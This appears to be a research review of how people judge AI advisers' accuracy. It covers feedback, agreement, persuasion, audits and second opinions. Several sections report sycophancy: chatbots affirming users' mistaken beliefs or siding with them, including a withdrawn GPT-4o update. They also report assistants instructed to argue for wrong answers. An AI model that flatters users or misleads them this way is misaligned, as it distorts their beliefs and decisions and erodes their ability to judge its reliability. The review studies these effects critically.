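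Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but never learned it in the second. The table shows how many switched on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record over four conversations | With feedback (123 people) | Without feedback (128 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

People who received feedback followed the always-right assistant clearly more often than the never-right one (p = 0.005), but the assistant's record made no difference without feedback. This difference between the two experiments was significant (p = 0.027), although they involved different students at different times.

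Even with feedback, 61% of people deferred to an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four. The researchers had picked a final question that participants felt unsure about, and their average confidence corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. Someone with that confidence who started with a flat prior would put the assistant's accuracy at 17% after four errors. By Bayes' rule, it would then have only a 12% chance of being right when it disagreed with her, so she should keep her own answer.

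A participant with a high opinion of chatbots might start as if she had already seen an assistant give nine right answers and one wrong one. After four errors, she would still put the assistant's accuracy at 64%, which gives it a 55% chance of being right on the final question. With the same prior, that chance is 71% for the assistant that was right half the time, 90% for the one that was always right, and 86% for any of them without feedback. These probabilities needn't match the experiment's results, which are the shares of people who switched, but the two rise and fall in much the same way.

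### Why agreement could reveal nothing

In every group, the assistant agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions. The researchers chose questions that she had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly.

| Assistant | Her two correct answers | Her two wrong answers | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | agrees with both | agrees with neither | 50% | 100% |
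| Right half the time | agrees with one | agrees with one | 50% | 50% |
| Never right | agrees with neither | agrees with both | 50% | 0% |

A participant using the consensus strategy would estimate that all three assistants were 50% accurate. Correcting for her own errors wouldn't help, because she was right on half of these questions, which makes the inverse formula divide by zero. Weighting by confidence would help little, since the researchers had picked answers she felt sure of, whether they were right or wrong.

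Pescetelli and Yeung, and Lu and Yin, found that people without feedback trust an adviser more when it agrees with them more. Jones and colleagues held agreement constant, so participants could judge the assistant's accuracy only from its arguments, and four conversations were not enough for them to do so. Their experiments therefore can't show whether people judge a chatbot by agreement when agreement varies.

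These findings also don't show that people would fail to notice in ordinary use that a chatbot was always wrong. If someone answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an always-right assistant would agree with 70% of her answers and an always-wrong one with 30%. Many people would notice such low agreement within 10 or 20 questions.

Agreement would have helped these participants very little no matter how the researchers had picked the questions, because participants were right on only 49% of the 30 questions, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The results apply best to subjects on which people's intuitions are no better than chance, which may well be subjects on which they ask for advice.

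### How persuasion hides disagreement

The conversations did give people some information about which answers were right. In the second experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant on one of the first four questions switched to its answer 83% of the time if the assistant was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. Across all four experiments, in cases where a track record could not explain the difference, arguing for the right answer raised the assistant's success by about 17 points among people who were 90% confident in their first answer. The difference was about one point among people who were 50% confident.

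Yet people who had resisted some claims from the assistant that was never right still followed it on the fifth question as often as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

Persuasion may also have made it harder to tell how accurate the assistant was. If people always kept an answer that the assistant supported, they ended the four conversations agreeing with it on about 3.7 questions when it was always right and 3.1 when it was never right. Someone who judged its accuracy by how often they ended up agreeing would estimate that the never-right assistant was right about 77% of the time. They would be mistaking the agreement fraction, which rises with an adviser's persuasiveness, for the agreement rate.

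### Confident answers and bare hints

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. For the final question, the researchers used the one that each person had been most confidently right about, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to this question. This made it harder for the assistant to persuade people. Half the participants talked to the assistant as before, and the others saw a single message that named an answer without giving reasons. The assistant's record was either perfect or entirely wrong.

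| Feedback | Assistant's record | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Never right | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Never right | 48% | 16% |

The main result held. With feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected whether people gave up a correct answer. Without feedback, the never-right assistant did slightly better in conversation than the always-right one, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35).

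Conversations changed 42% of answers overall, and hints changed 17%. But the assistant's record seems to have affected switching similarly in both. After feedback, the odds of switching were about eight times higher with the always-right assistant in conversation and about five times higher with hints, and the difference between these ratios was not significant (p = 0.57). The record affected changes in confidence more in conversation than with hints, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Jones and colleagues think people mainly learned how good a signal the assistant's answer was, as they might with a warning light, and that conversation added persuasion.

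Arguments helped people tell true claims from false ones. On the earlier questions without feedback, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones in conversation. With hints without arguments, they accepted 25% of true claims and 32% of false ones, so they could not tell true from false.

Outcome feedback made switching seem sensible, though the 67% figure looks alarming because these people abandoned correct answers that they felt sure of. They had just learned that the assistant's four earlier answers were all correct and that two of their own four, also confident ones, were wrong. If someone concludes from this that her confident answers are right only half the time, then the chance that the assistant is right when it disagrees with her equals her estimate of its accuracy, which should be high after four correct answers. People without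 feedback had no such reason to doubt themselves.

### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the model was switched to GPT-5, and some participants took its place as adviser and argued for assigned answers. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and 263 of them answered a final question. The adviser had been right in either all or half of the earlier conversations.

People ended up with GPT-5's answer in 83% of all conversations and with a human adviser's in 65%. On the final question, having a perfect record instead of a mixed one raised GPT-5's success rate from 55% to 90%. The record made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%).

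People did notice the human advisers' records. They estimated that human and AI advisers with perfect records had said incorrect things about equally often. But only the AI's record made people rate it as more reliable. The human advisers' explanations may be the reason. Even when their assigned answer was right, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may therefore learn from feedback that an adviser was right, but see from his explanation that he didn't know why.

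The researchers never told participants whether their adviser was a person or a program. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but those with human advisers did no better than chance, and their guesses made no significant difference to whether they were persuaded. Persuasion seems to have depended on what the advisers wrote.

### Trust that starts high

When people first disagreed with GPT-5, before they had seen whether its answers were right, 83% deferred to it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, the rates were 90% and 51%, but neither increase was significant. In the first experiment, when the assistant was never right, the share of disagreements in which it persuaded people fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in language models and feedback mostly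 lowers it.

Trust may also rise a little. The first disagreements in that comparison contained more true claims, which are easier to defend, than the final ones did. When the researchers compared conversations with equal shares of true and false claims, GPT-5's success rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), although the evidence for a rise was weaker under a second method of adjusting for whether claims were true (p = 0.10).

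Trust falling more than it rises doesn't show that people weigh errors more heavily, because trust that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. High initial trust isn't necessarily naive either. Most participants had probably used chatbots before, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had instructed this one to mislead them. Without those instructions, the model could have answered the questions correctly.

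### What people reported and what they did

After the first experiment, people rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The never-right assistant scored 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right one 4.1. Yet 61% of the people with the never-right assistant had just taken its advice. Timing may explain some of this mismatch, because they gave the rating after learning the fifth answer, when about half of them had seen the assistant get a fifth answer wrong.

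In the second experiment, people who got no feedback rated the never-right assistant as having said more incorrect things than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally on the final question. A vague suspicion may not be enough to make people choose their own guess over a fluent argument.

People were also poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. Those who got feedback and used the never-right assistant thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The difference matters because an assistant that makes honest mistakes may do better on an easier question, whereas one instructed to mislead won't.

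Jones and colleagues acknowledge limits to these experiments. Participants earned no money for correct answers, all five conversations took place in one session, and the assistant had to defend an assigned answer, which chatbots don't normally do.

### Agreement that follows the user

Chatbots in ordinary use tend to err by adopting the user's view, which researchers call sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines it as output that affirms users' stated beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

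Models are agreeable partly because developers reward them in training for responses that users like. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) note in *Invisible Saboteurs* that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training signal that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophancy breaks an assumption behind every earlier estimate from agreement, that the model would have given the same answer if the person had held the opposite view. Suppose the loan officer tells a model her opinion before asking for its own. Let A be the agreement rate and q the model's accuracy if it had not known her opinion, and let p be her accuracy. If the model drops its own answer for hers in a share s of the cases where they would have disagreed, then:

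- New agreement rate = A + s × (1 − A)
- New accuracy = (1 − s) × q + s × p

The table uses the earlier example of an officer who is right 70% of the time and an independent model that is right 80% of the time.

| Disagreements in which the model adopts her answer | Agreement rate | True accuracy | Estimate from the inverse formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 66% | 79% | 90% |
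| 20% | 70% | 78% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% | 75% | 128% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 175% |

As the model becomes more sycophantic, it appears more accurate while its actual accuracy falls. If it gives in to an officer in only a fifth of their disagreements, and she carefully corrects for her own errors, she will conclude that it is almost never wrong. If she were more accurate than the model, copying her would make it more accurate, but she would gain nothing from asking it.

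A model that merely shares her errors can produce the same agreement rate. Because it learned from the same records, it would reject the same self-employed applicants even if she had said nothing. To separate the two cases, the study of warm language models asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". The increase in errors measures how far the model follows the user, since errors it makes both times cancel out. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong when asked plainly and 32 wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, the 12 extra errors come from following the user. Some of the other 20 may still match the user's own mistakes.

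Giving way to a user isn't always sycophantic. Jones and colleagues' assistants had instructions never to change their answer, but they still conceded in 8% of the conversations where their answer was wrong, and in only one of the 1,467 where it was right. A concession from those assistants was therefore strong evidence that their original answer was wrong, much stronger than a concession from a sycophantic assistant, which also gives way to mistaken users.

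### Ratings of assistants that agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is rarely a true outcome to check. They first asked 11 language models about 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models said, on average, that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

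Two experiments then measured how people responded. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI response that told them they were right or wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable or unreasonable. The table shows how much higher average ratings were when the AI took the person's side.

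| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one had been in the right | +62% | +25% |

All these differences were highly significant. People's opinion of themselves changed much more than their opinion of the AI, as in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment, where agreement mainly raised people's confidence in their own ability. The final version of the work had more than 2,400 participants, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports the same preference for the agreeable AI.

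A person who weighs evidence correctly would also trust an assistant more after it agreed with her, so the direction of these effects doesn't show a bias. Participants' mistake was to treat the AI's position as an independent opinion when the researchers had fixed it in advance. They had little chance of discovering this from one conversation. They called the AI fair or objective about as often when it took their side as when it didn't.

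The experiments compared against an AI that told people they were wrong, so they can't show whether people reward agreement or punish criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps separate these explanations because it included an unmodified assistant. Average trust was 4.26 for that assistant and 3.73 for an "objective" version, and average satisfaction was 4.41 and 3.76. The unmodified assistant did not differ significantly from two versions made deliberately sycophantic. This could mean that people mostly punish a lack of agreement. But Cheng and colleagues found that commercial models already took users' side about as often as their own sycophantic version did, so the unmodified assistant may have been agreeable enough that more agreement made no difference.

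### Perceived bias

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, comparing chatbots that validated people's political views with chatbots that challenged them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and talking to a disagreeable one had the opposite effect.

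*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. The first used GPT-4o to discuss gun control with 1,083 people. The second used GPT-5 with 1,019 people and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people, and compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment.

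Users who judge a chatbot by agreement may be able to discount praise, but a selection of true facts that all support their view is harder to discount, because each fact is accurate when checked. Users would need to see the omitted facts to notice the bias. Neither Rathje's experiments nor Cheng's gave participants outcome feedback, so they can't show whether it would have reduced the preference for agreement.

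### Whether people notice

Bo and colleagues asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, a task with right answers, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to support the student's beliefs. The two scored almost the same on general computing questions (82% and 80% at college level), but when a question contained a mistaken belief, a grader found the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one 23%.

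In pilot tests, students who asked what was wrong with the code got much the same help from both chatbots. The researchers therefore had participants write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from these. Writing down a theory first is normally a good way to keep a person's judgement independent, but once she tells the chatbot her theory, the chatbot's answers may be influenced by it.

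Students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and the repaired one with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one. They rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. Another model that knew the solutions gave both chatbots a list of the student's misconceptions, so the less sycophantic one was probably better at correcting mistakes than an ordinary chatbot. A sample of 24 could also be too small to detect a moderate difference in ratings.

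These students had some feedback, since they could run the program and see how well it performed. But a performance score reflects every change a student has made, so she may not know which piece of advice was bad. She also used each chatbot on a different program, so she could blame a poor result on the task. Jones and colleagues' participants learned after each conversation whether that answer was right, which is much easier to learn from.

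People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a 2026 study that developed a questionnaire for this, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large gap. But recognising sycophancy may not stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same split between opinion and behaviour that Jones and colleagues found.

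In principle, a long run of agreement should make a user suspect that an assistant is copying her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it simply copies her, and that otherwise it is independent and right 80% of the time. If she is 60% sure of an answer and the assistant agrees, the chance that she is right rises to 69%, compared with 86% if she knew the assistant was independent. The chance that it is copying her also rises, from 50% to 64%. After ten such agreements in a row, she should be more than 99% sure that it is copying. A single disagreement would show that it does not always copy her, but real assistants that defer to the user only some of the time are much harder to detect.

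The example also shows how a careful reasoner can go wrong. If the assistant is copying her, its first agreement should not have changed her confidence, even though she had good reason to raise it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a formal model in which this happens repeatedly to a user who updates her beliefs perfectly. The user proposes a hunch, the assistant affirms it, and she returns with a bolder version for it to affirm.

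Human Progress reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from a sycophantic AI, which flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. On average, the advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Perhaps even lopsided advice mentions points the user had overlooked.

Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 38 people's real conversations with chatbots over two weeks. They found that a chatbot that stores details about its user can become more likely to agree with them during long conversations. Without outcomes to check, the user could easily mistake this increase in agreement for an increase in accuracy.

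## Ways to correct a judgement based on agreement

Agreement can mislead people because they don't know how accurate they are or which errors they share with the model. To correct their judgement, they can find out the true answers to some cases, learn more about their own accuracy or the model's, or ask another source. Researchers have tested all of these, and learning the true answers has worked best.

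### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, a person picks past cases at random, finds out the true answers and counts how often the model was right. If it got 40 of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 67% to 89%. If it got 160 of 200 right, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

Checking a model against the outcomes of 50 cases can be enough to show that it is badly overrated. Suppose a loan officer and her model are each right about 70 of 100 applicants, and the model repeats 80% of her errors, so that they agree on 88. In a check of 50 cases, the model would typically be right on 35, which gives a confidence interval of 56% to 81% for its accuracy. This excludes the 88% she would have guessed from agreement. The check works whether or not their errors are independent, and it also measures her own accuracy if she wrote down her first answers.

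More experience with a model, without true answers, seems to help much less than being shown its accuracy. In the experiment where participants never learned the outcomes, Jones and colleagues found no systematic change over the conversations in how often the assistant persuaded people, whatever its record. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, a single screen showing the model's accuracy removed the clear effect of earlier agreement.

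True answers can be hard to obtain. A hospital can send a few randomly chosen patients for a test they would not otherwise have had, but a loan officer would have to lend to people she wanted to refuse. If 80% of them would default, lending to 20 of them would lead to about 16 defaults. A lender might accept that for small loans, but a court can hardly release defendants at random to measure a model's accuracy.

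An audit also goes out of date. Suppose a model is right about 90% of employed applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, and a quarter of the applicants are self-employed. An audit will estimate its accuracy at about 80%. If the self-employed share later rises to half, accuracy falls to 70% even though the model hasn't changed. The audit's confidence interval doesn't allow for this, since it covers only random sampling error.

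### Why auditing disagreements is not enough

It is tempting to check only the cases where the person and the model disagree, because on a yes-or-no question one of them must be wrong. Let D be the share of cases on which they disagree and w the share of those that the model gets right. The person gets the rest right, and on all other cases they are right or wrong together. So if q is the model's accuracy and p is hers:

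- q − p = Dw − D(1 − w) = D(2w − 1)

Suppose a person and a model disagree on 30 of 100 cases, and the model is right on 20 of those and the person on the other 10. The model is then 10 points more accurate than the person, but the person still can't tell how accurate either of them is.

| Agreed answers that are right | Her accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 70 | 80% | 90% |
| 60 of 70 | 70% | 80% |
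| 35 of 70 | 45% | 55% |

She can use the 10-point gap to decide whose answer to prefer when they differ, but not to decide whether to rely on an answer they share or pay for a further check. If she and the model both wrongly reject self-employed applicants, an audit of their disagreements won't include those mistakes.

She can get both figures by auditing some cases of each kind and weighting the results:

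- Model's accuracy = (1 − D) × share of agreed answers that are right + D × w

In the middle row of the table, an audit of 25 agreed cases and 25 disagreements estimates the model's accuracy as precisely as 50 cases picked at random. It also estimates the gap between her accuracy and the model's to within about 11 points, instead of 15. Auditing 50 disagreements would narrow that margin to 8 points but would not detect errors she and the model share. She has to apply the weights, because counting the model's hits without them would put its accuracy at about 76% instead of 80%.

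An audit of agreed answers can easily miss rare shared errors. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a random sample of 25 will contain no errors more than a quarter of the time.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

In principle, a person who overrates her own accuracy should stop underrating a good model once she learns her true score. But if she learns it by seeing the true answers to a set of cases, she can score the model on the same cases without inferring its accuracy from agreement. Her own score is most useful when it comes from another source, such as an earlier test.

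He and colleagues tested whether correcting people's opinion of their own performance improves their use of advice. In their study, 249 people answered four-option logic questions with help from an AI system that was right on four of every six. After the first six questions, participants guessed how many of their final answers were right. Those who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who guessed correctly. Their final answers were also less accurate (45% correct, compared with 61%).

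Overrating oneself may well lead people to ignore good advice, but ignoring good advice could also make people appear to overrate themselves. The researchers compared each person's guess with their score after advice, and rejecting good advice lowered that score. People who rejected it were therefore more likely to be counted as overrating themselves, even if their opinion of their own ability was no higher than anyone else's.

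Half the participants then took a tutorial with four more questions, which showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. People who had overrated themselves improved from 27% to 41% correct on the questions where they disagreed with the AI, though this fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Among people who had underrated themselves, overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

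He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made this last group feel superior to the AI. But chance could explain much of the pattern. Six questions are a small sample, so people who scored better than they expected had often been lucky, and those who scored worse had often been unlucky. Both groups would have moved back towards the average on the next six questions without any tutorial. Overall, people who took the tutorial and people who did not showed no significant difference in reliance or accuracy on the last six questions. This comparison is fairer because the researchers assigned the tutorial at random.

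### Practice at finding the model's errors

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried teaching people about the model's weaknesses instead. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI system advised them and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. The system was right about eight of every ten reviews, but participants did not know this.

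Three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight reviews, between two sets of ten other reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's advice was right. After each review, they learned whether the advice was right and which highlights they had missed. The researchers wanted people to discover that the advice and highlights were not always reliable, and so get better at telling good advice from bad.

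The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy or their use of its advice. In the groups that did the exercise, the switch fraction fell from 0.34 to 0.28 and final accuracy from 67% to 63%. Switching fell most, from 0.39 to 0.29, when the exercise began with the AI's worst cases. But the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the one without the exercise, so the evidence that the exercise did harm is weak.

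The practice cases may have worked against the researchers' aim. The AI was right on only four of the eight reviews in the exercise, so anyone who counted would have put its accuracy at about 50%, far below its usual 80%. The tutorial in the logic experiment had the same problem, because its advice was right on two of four questions. Examples of a model's failures can show people what its errors look like, but people also need to know how common those errors are.

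Participants in the debugging study also had little evidence of the AI's accuracy before the exercise. Their average agreement fraction was 0.66 and their average switch fraction was 0.31, which implies that their first answers matched the AI's only about half the time. The AI was 80% accurate, so if its errors were independent of theirs, their first answers were little better than guesses, and they could learn almost nothing about its accuracy from agreement. They estimated that the AI was right on 5.8 reviews out of ten and that their own final answers would be right on about 6.5.

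Feedback also lowered reliance in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment. Relying less on the model may have been reasonable there, because it was right on only about half of the hard cases. The hotel-review participants, by contrast, would have done much better by following the AI every time.

### Published accuracy and running scores

A model's maker can easily tell users how accurate it is, but the figure may not change what they do. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment in which 281 people decided ten loan applications with a system that was right on seven. One group saw only the system's predictions. A second group was also told that it was 75% accurate. A third was given both the figure and an analogy comparing it with the punctuality of French trains, the efficacy of a vaccine or the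 reliability of a weather forecast.

The accuracy figure had no significant effect on reliance. Final decisions were right 54% of the time without it and 55% with it, both well below the system's own score. People who also read an analogy did worse, at 48%. People's opinion of the thing in the analogy can affect how much they trust the system. One participant didn't trust seven-day weather forecasts and so didn't trust the system either.

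The researchers suspect that people ignored the figure because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, people working without advice were right on only 43% of the applications, and on 20% of the ones the researchers had chosen as difficult. Many participants may therefore have been confident in wrong opinions. Or they may have already assumed a figure close to 75%. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, only figures of 90% or 95% made people rely on a model more than having no figure did.

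A running score lets people compare their own results directly with the model's. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had people manage an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 rounds, an algorithm suggested a quantity after they had made their own estimate. One group also saw the algorithm's total profit so far beside their own.

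That group ended up trusting the algorithm more than people who got only its suggestions (4.84 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). But the group followed the algorithm in 48% of rounds, compared with 45% for people who got only suggestions, a difference that could have been chance. Only 52 of the 609 participants in the experiment earned more than the algorithm, so most people in both groups would have earned more by following it more often.

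The averages may hide some learning. In the study's regression, people who saw the running score followed the algorithm slightly less often than the others at first, but roughly ten points more often by the end. But the researchers recruited the running-score group in September 2022 and the others in May, so differences between the groups could also have contributed.

Running totals help most when single outcomes are a poor guide. The most profitable number of loaves differs from the most likely demand because running out and throwing bread away have different costs. Altintas and colleagues think some participants wrongly judged the algorithm by how close it came to each day's demand. With a profit total, participants can see the right standard and don't have to add up the results themselves.

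*Engaging with AI*, a 2025 study, compared several ways of presenting advice. Users appreciated a display of comparison information but still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. When the AI asked them questions, they became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones.

### Asking a second source

A second opinion is useful if its errors are independent of both the person's and the model's. Suppose the loan officer is 70% accurate, her model is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. When they agree, they have a 90% chance of being right. If a second model that is also 80% accurate independently gives the same answer, that chance rises to 97%. If the second model copies the first in half of all cases, the chance rises to only 93%, and if it always copies the first, the chance stays at 90%.

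Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection. Shared errors also make the three-judge method of estimating accuracy unreliable.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three experiments. In the first, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a model that was right on 15. Some also saw another worker's judgement. The researchers chose these workers from a pilot by how often they agreed with the model, which was often (77% of the time), about half the time or rarely (30%).

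Second opinions made people less likely to accept the model's wrong answers but also more likely to reject its right ones, so their accuracy did not change significantly. For the workers who agreed most, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 12 points and rejection of right answers rose by 6 points. With changes of that size, second opinions would improve final accuracy only if the model were right less than about 66% of the time.

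The quality of the second opinions largely explains this. The researchers report how often the workers agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong, which is enough to calculate how accurate the workers were.

| Workers' agreement with the model | Their accuracy | Chance the model is right if they agree | Chance the model is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (77%) | 72% | 80% | 57% |
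| Medium (51%) | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Low (30%) | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The model was right 75% of the time, so the opinions in the bottom two rows were almost useless for checking it, yet people relied on the model significantly less when those workers disagreed with it. The workers in the top row were fairly accurate, but they repeated 60% of the model's errors. Their agreement therefore raised the chance that the model was right to only 80%, compared with 88% if their errors had been independent of the model's.

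In the second experiment, with 516 people, it made no significant difference whether participants thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may use agreement between the two sources as a quick guide to the model's accuracy, without working out which is right in a given case.

In the third experiment, people saw second opinions only if they asked for them, and most never did. The 31 who asked at least once and got opinions from the workers who agreed most with the model accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for matched people who had no second opinions. They did not reject significantly more of its right answers. This is promising, but the comparison was exploratory, and people who ask for a second opinion may already be more careful in ways the matching could not capture.

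A second source can also do harm by confirming a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that people who saw the separate outputs behind a piece of AI advice caught fewer of its errors when the outputs matched. It also cites research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

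### Larger panels

Advice from more models does not always make people's decisions more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five models that were each right 70% of the time. People made more accurate decisions with three models than with one when they predicted incomes (74% against 71%) or speed-dating choices (68% against 64%), but not when they predicted reoffending. Five models did not improve accuracy further.

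Unanimous panels were the most persuasive, even when they were wrong. In the income task with three models, people who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three models gave the same wrong answer, compared with 60% when only two did. The models were decision trees drawn from the same collection and trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models.

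*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works out how often independent advisers should disagree. Condorcet's theorem shows that a majority of independent advisers who do better than chance becomes more reliable as the group grows. But a large group will also usually include some dissenters. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent 61% of the time, so a person who treats every disagreement as a sign of failure will distrust a very good panel.

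A close vote should lower a person's confidence in the majority. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

The same arithmetic can point to shared errors without any true answers. Five independent advisers who are each 80% accurate should all agree in about a third of cases. If they all agree in 70%, they may be copying one another's mistakes, but they may also be more accurate than she thought or have had a run of easy questions. Sasahara and colleagues call this lack of disagreement a dissent deficit, and treat it as evidence of dependence only after allowing for those other explanations. She would again need some true answers to rule them out.

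### Audits and feedback at work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short online experiments. It is hard to find workplace trials from 2025 and 2026 that compare staff who receive audit results with staff who don't, but organisations collect some of the information such trials would need. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes how a Moscow health service monitored a model that reads breast scans. Radiologists agreed with the model in 79.2% of 8,406 responses from 33 users.

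That figure alone is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. If it came from yes-or-no judgements made before the radiologists saw the model's answer, and they were right 90% of the time, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 89%. If they had already seen its answer, some of the agreement may reflect its influence. The Moscow service ran at least five calibration tests on the model, the fifth of them before the city's compulsory insurance system began paying for AI readings in January 2023. Repeated testing is a better safeguard than the agreement rate, and can pick up changes in a model that radiologists might miss if they share its errors.

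*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It lists feedback on the system's performance among the influences on that match, along with explanations and confidence signals. This list doesn't show how much the feedback contributed by itself.

Large field experiments are possible, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, which used 19,545 applications at a selective American college. They randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw, but not what the officers knew about either model's accuracy. An experiment on feedback could use a similar design, giving some officers regular audit results, but it would also have to follow them over many decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making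 Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) records, as a separate feature of each trial, whether it took explicit steps to measure how effects change with repeated use.

Audits at work may also affect reliance for reasons unrelated to accuracy, because managers can use them to see who followed the model. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied workers' concern about their image in an experiment where some knew that an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on AI recommendations. An employer who wants staff to learn from an audit could give each person their own results and show managers only the model's results.
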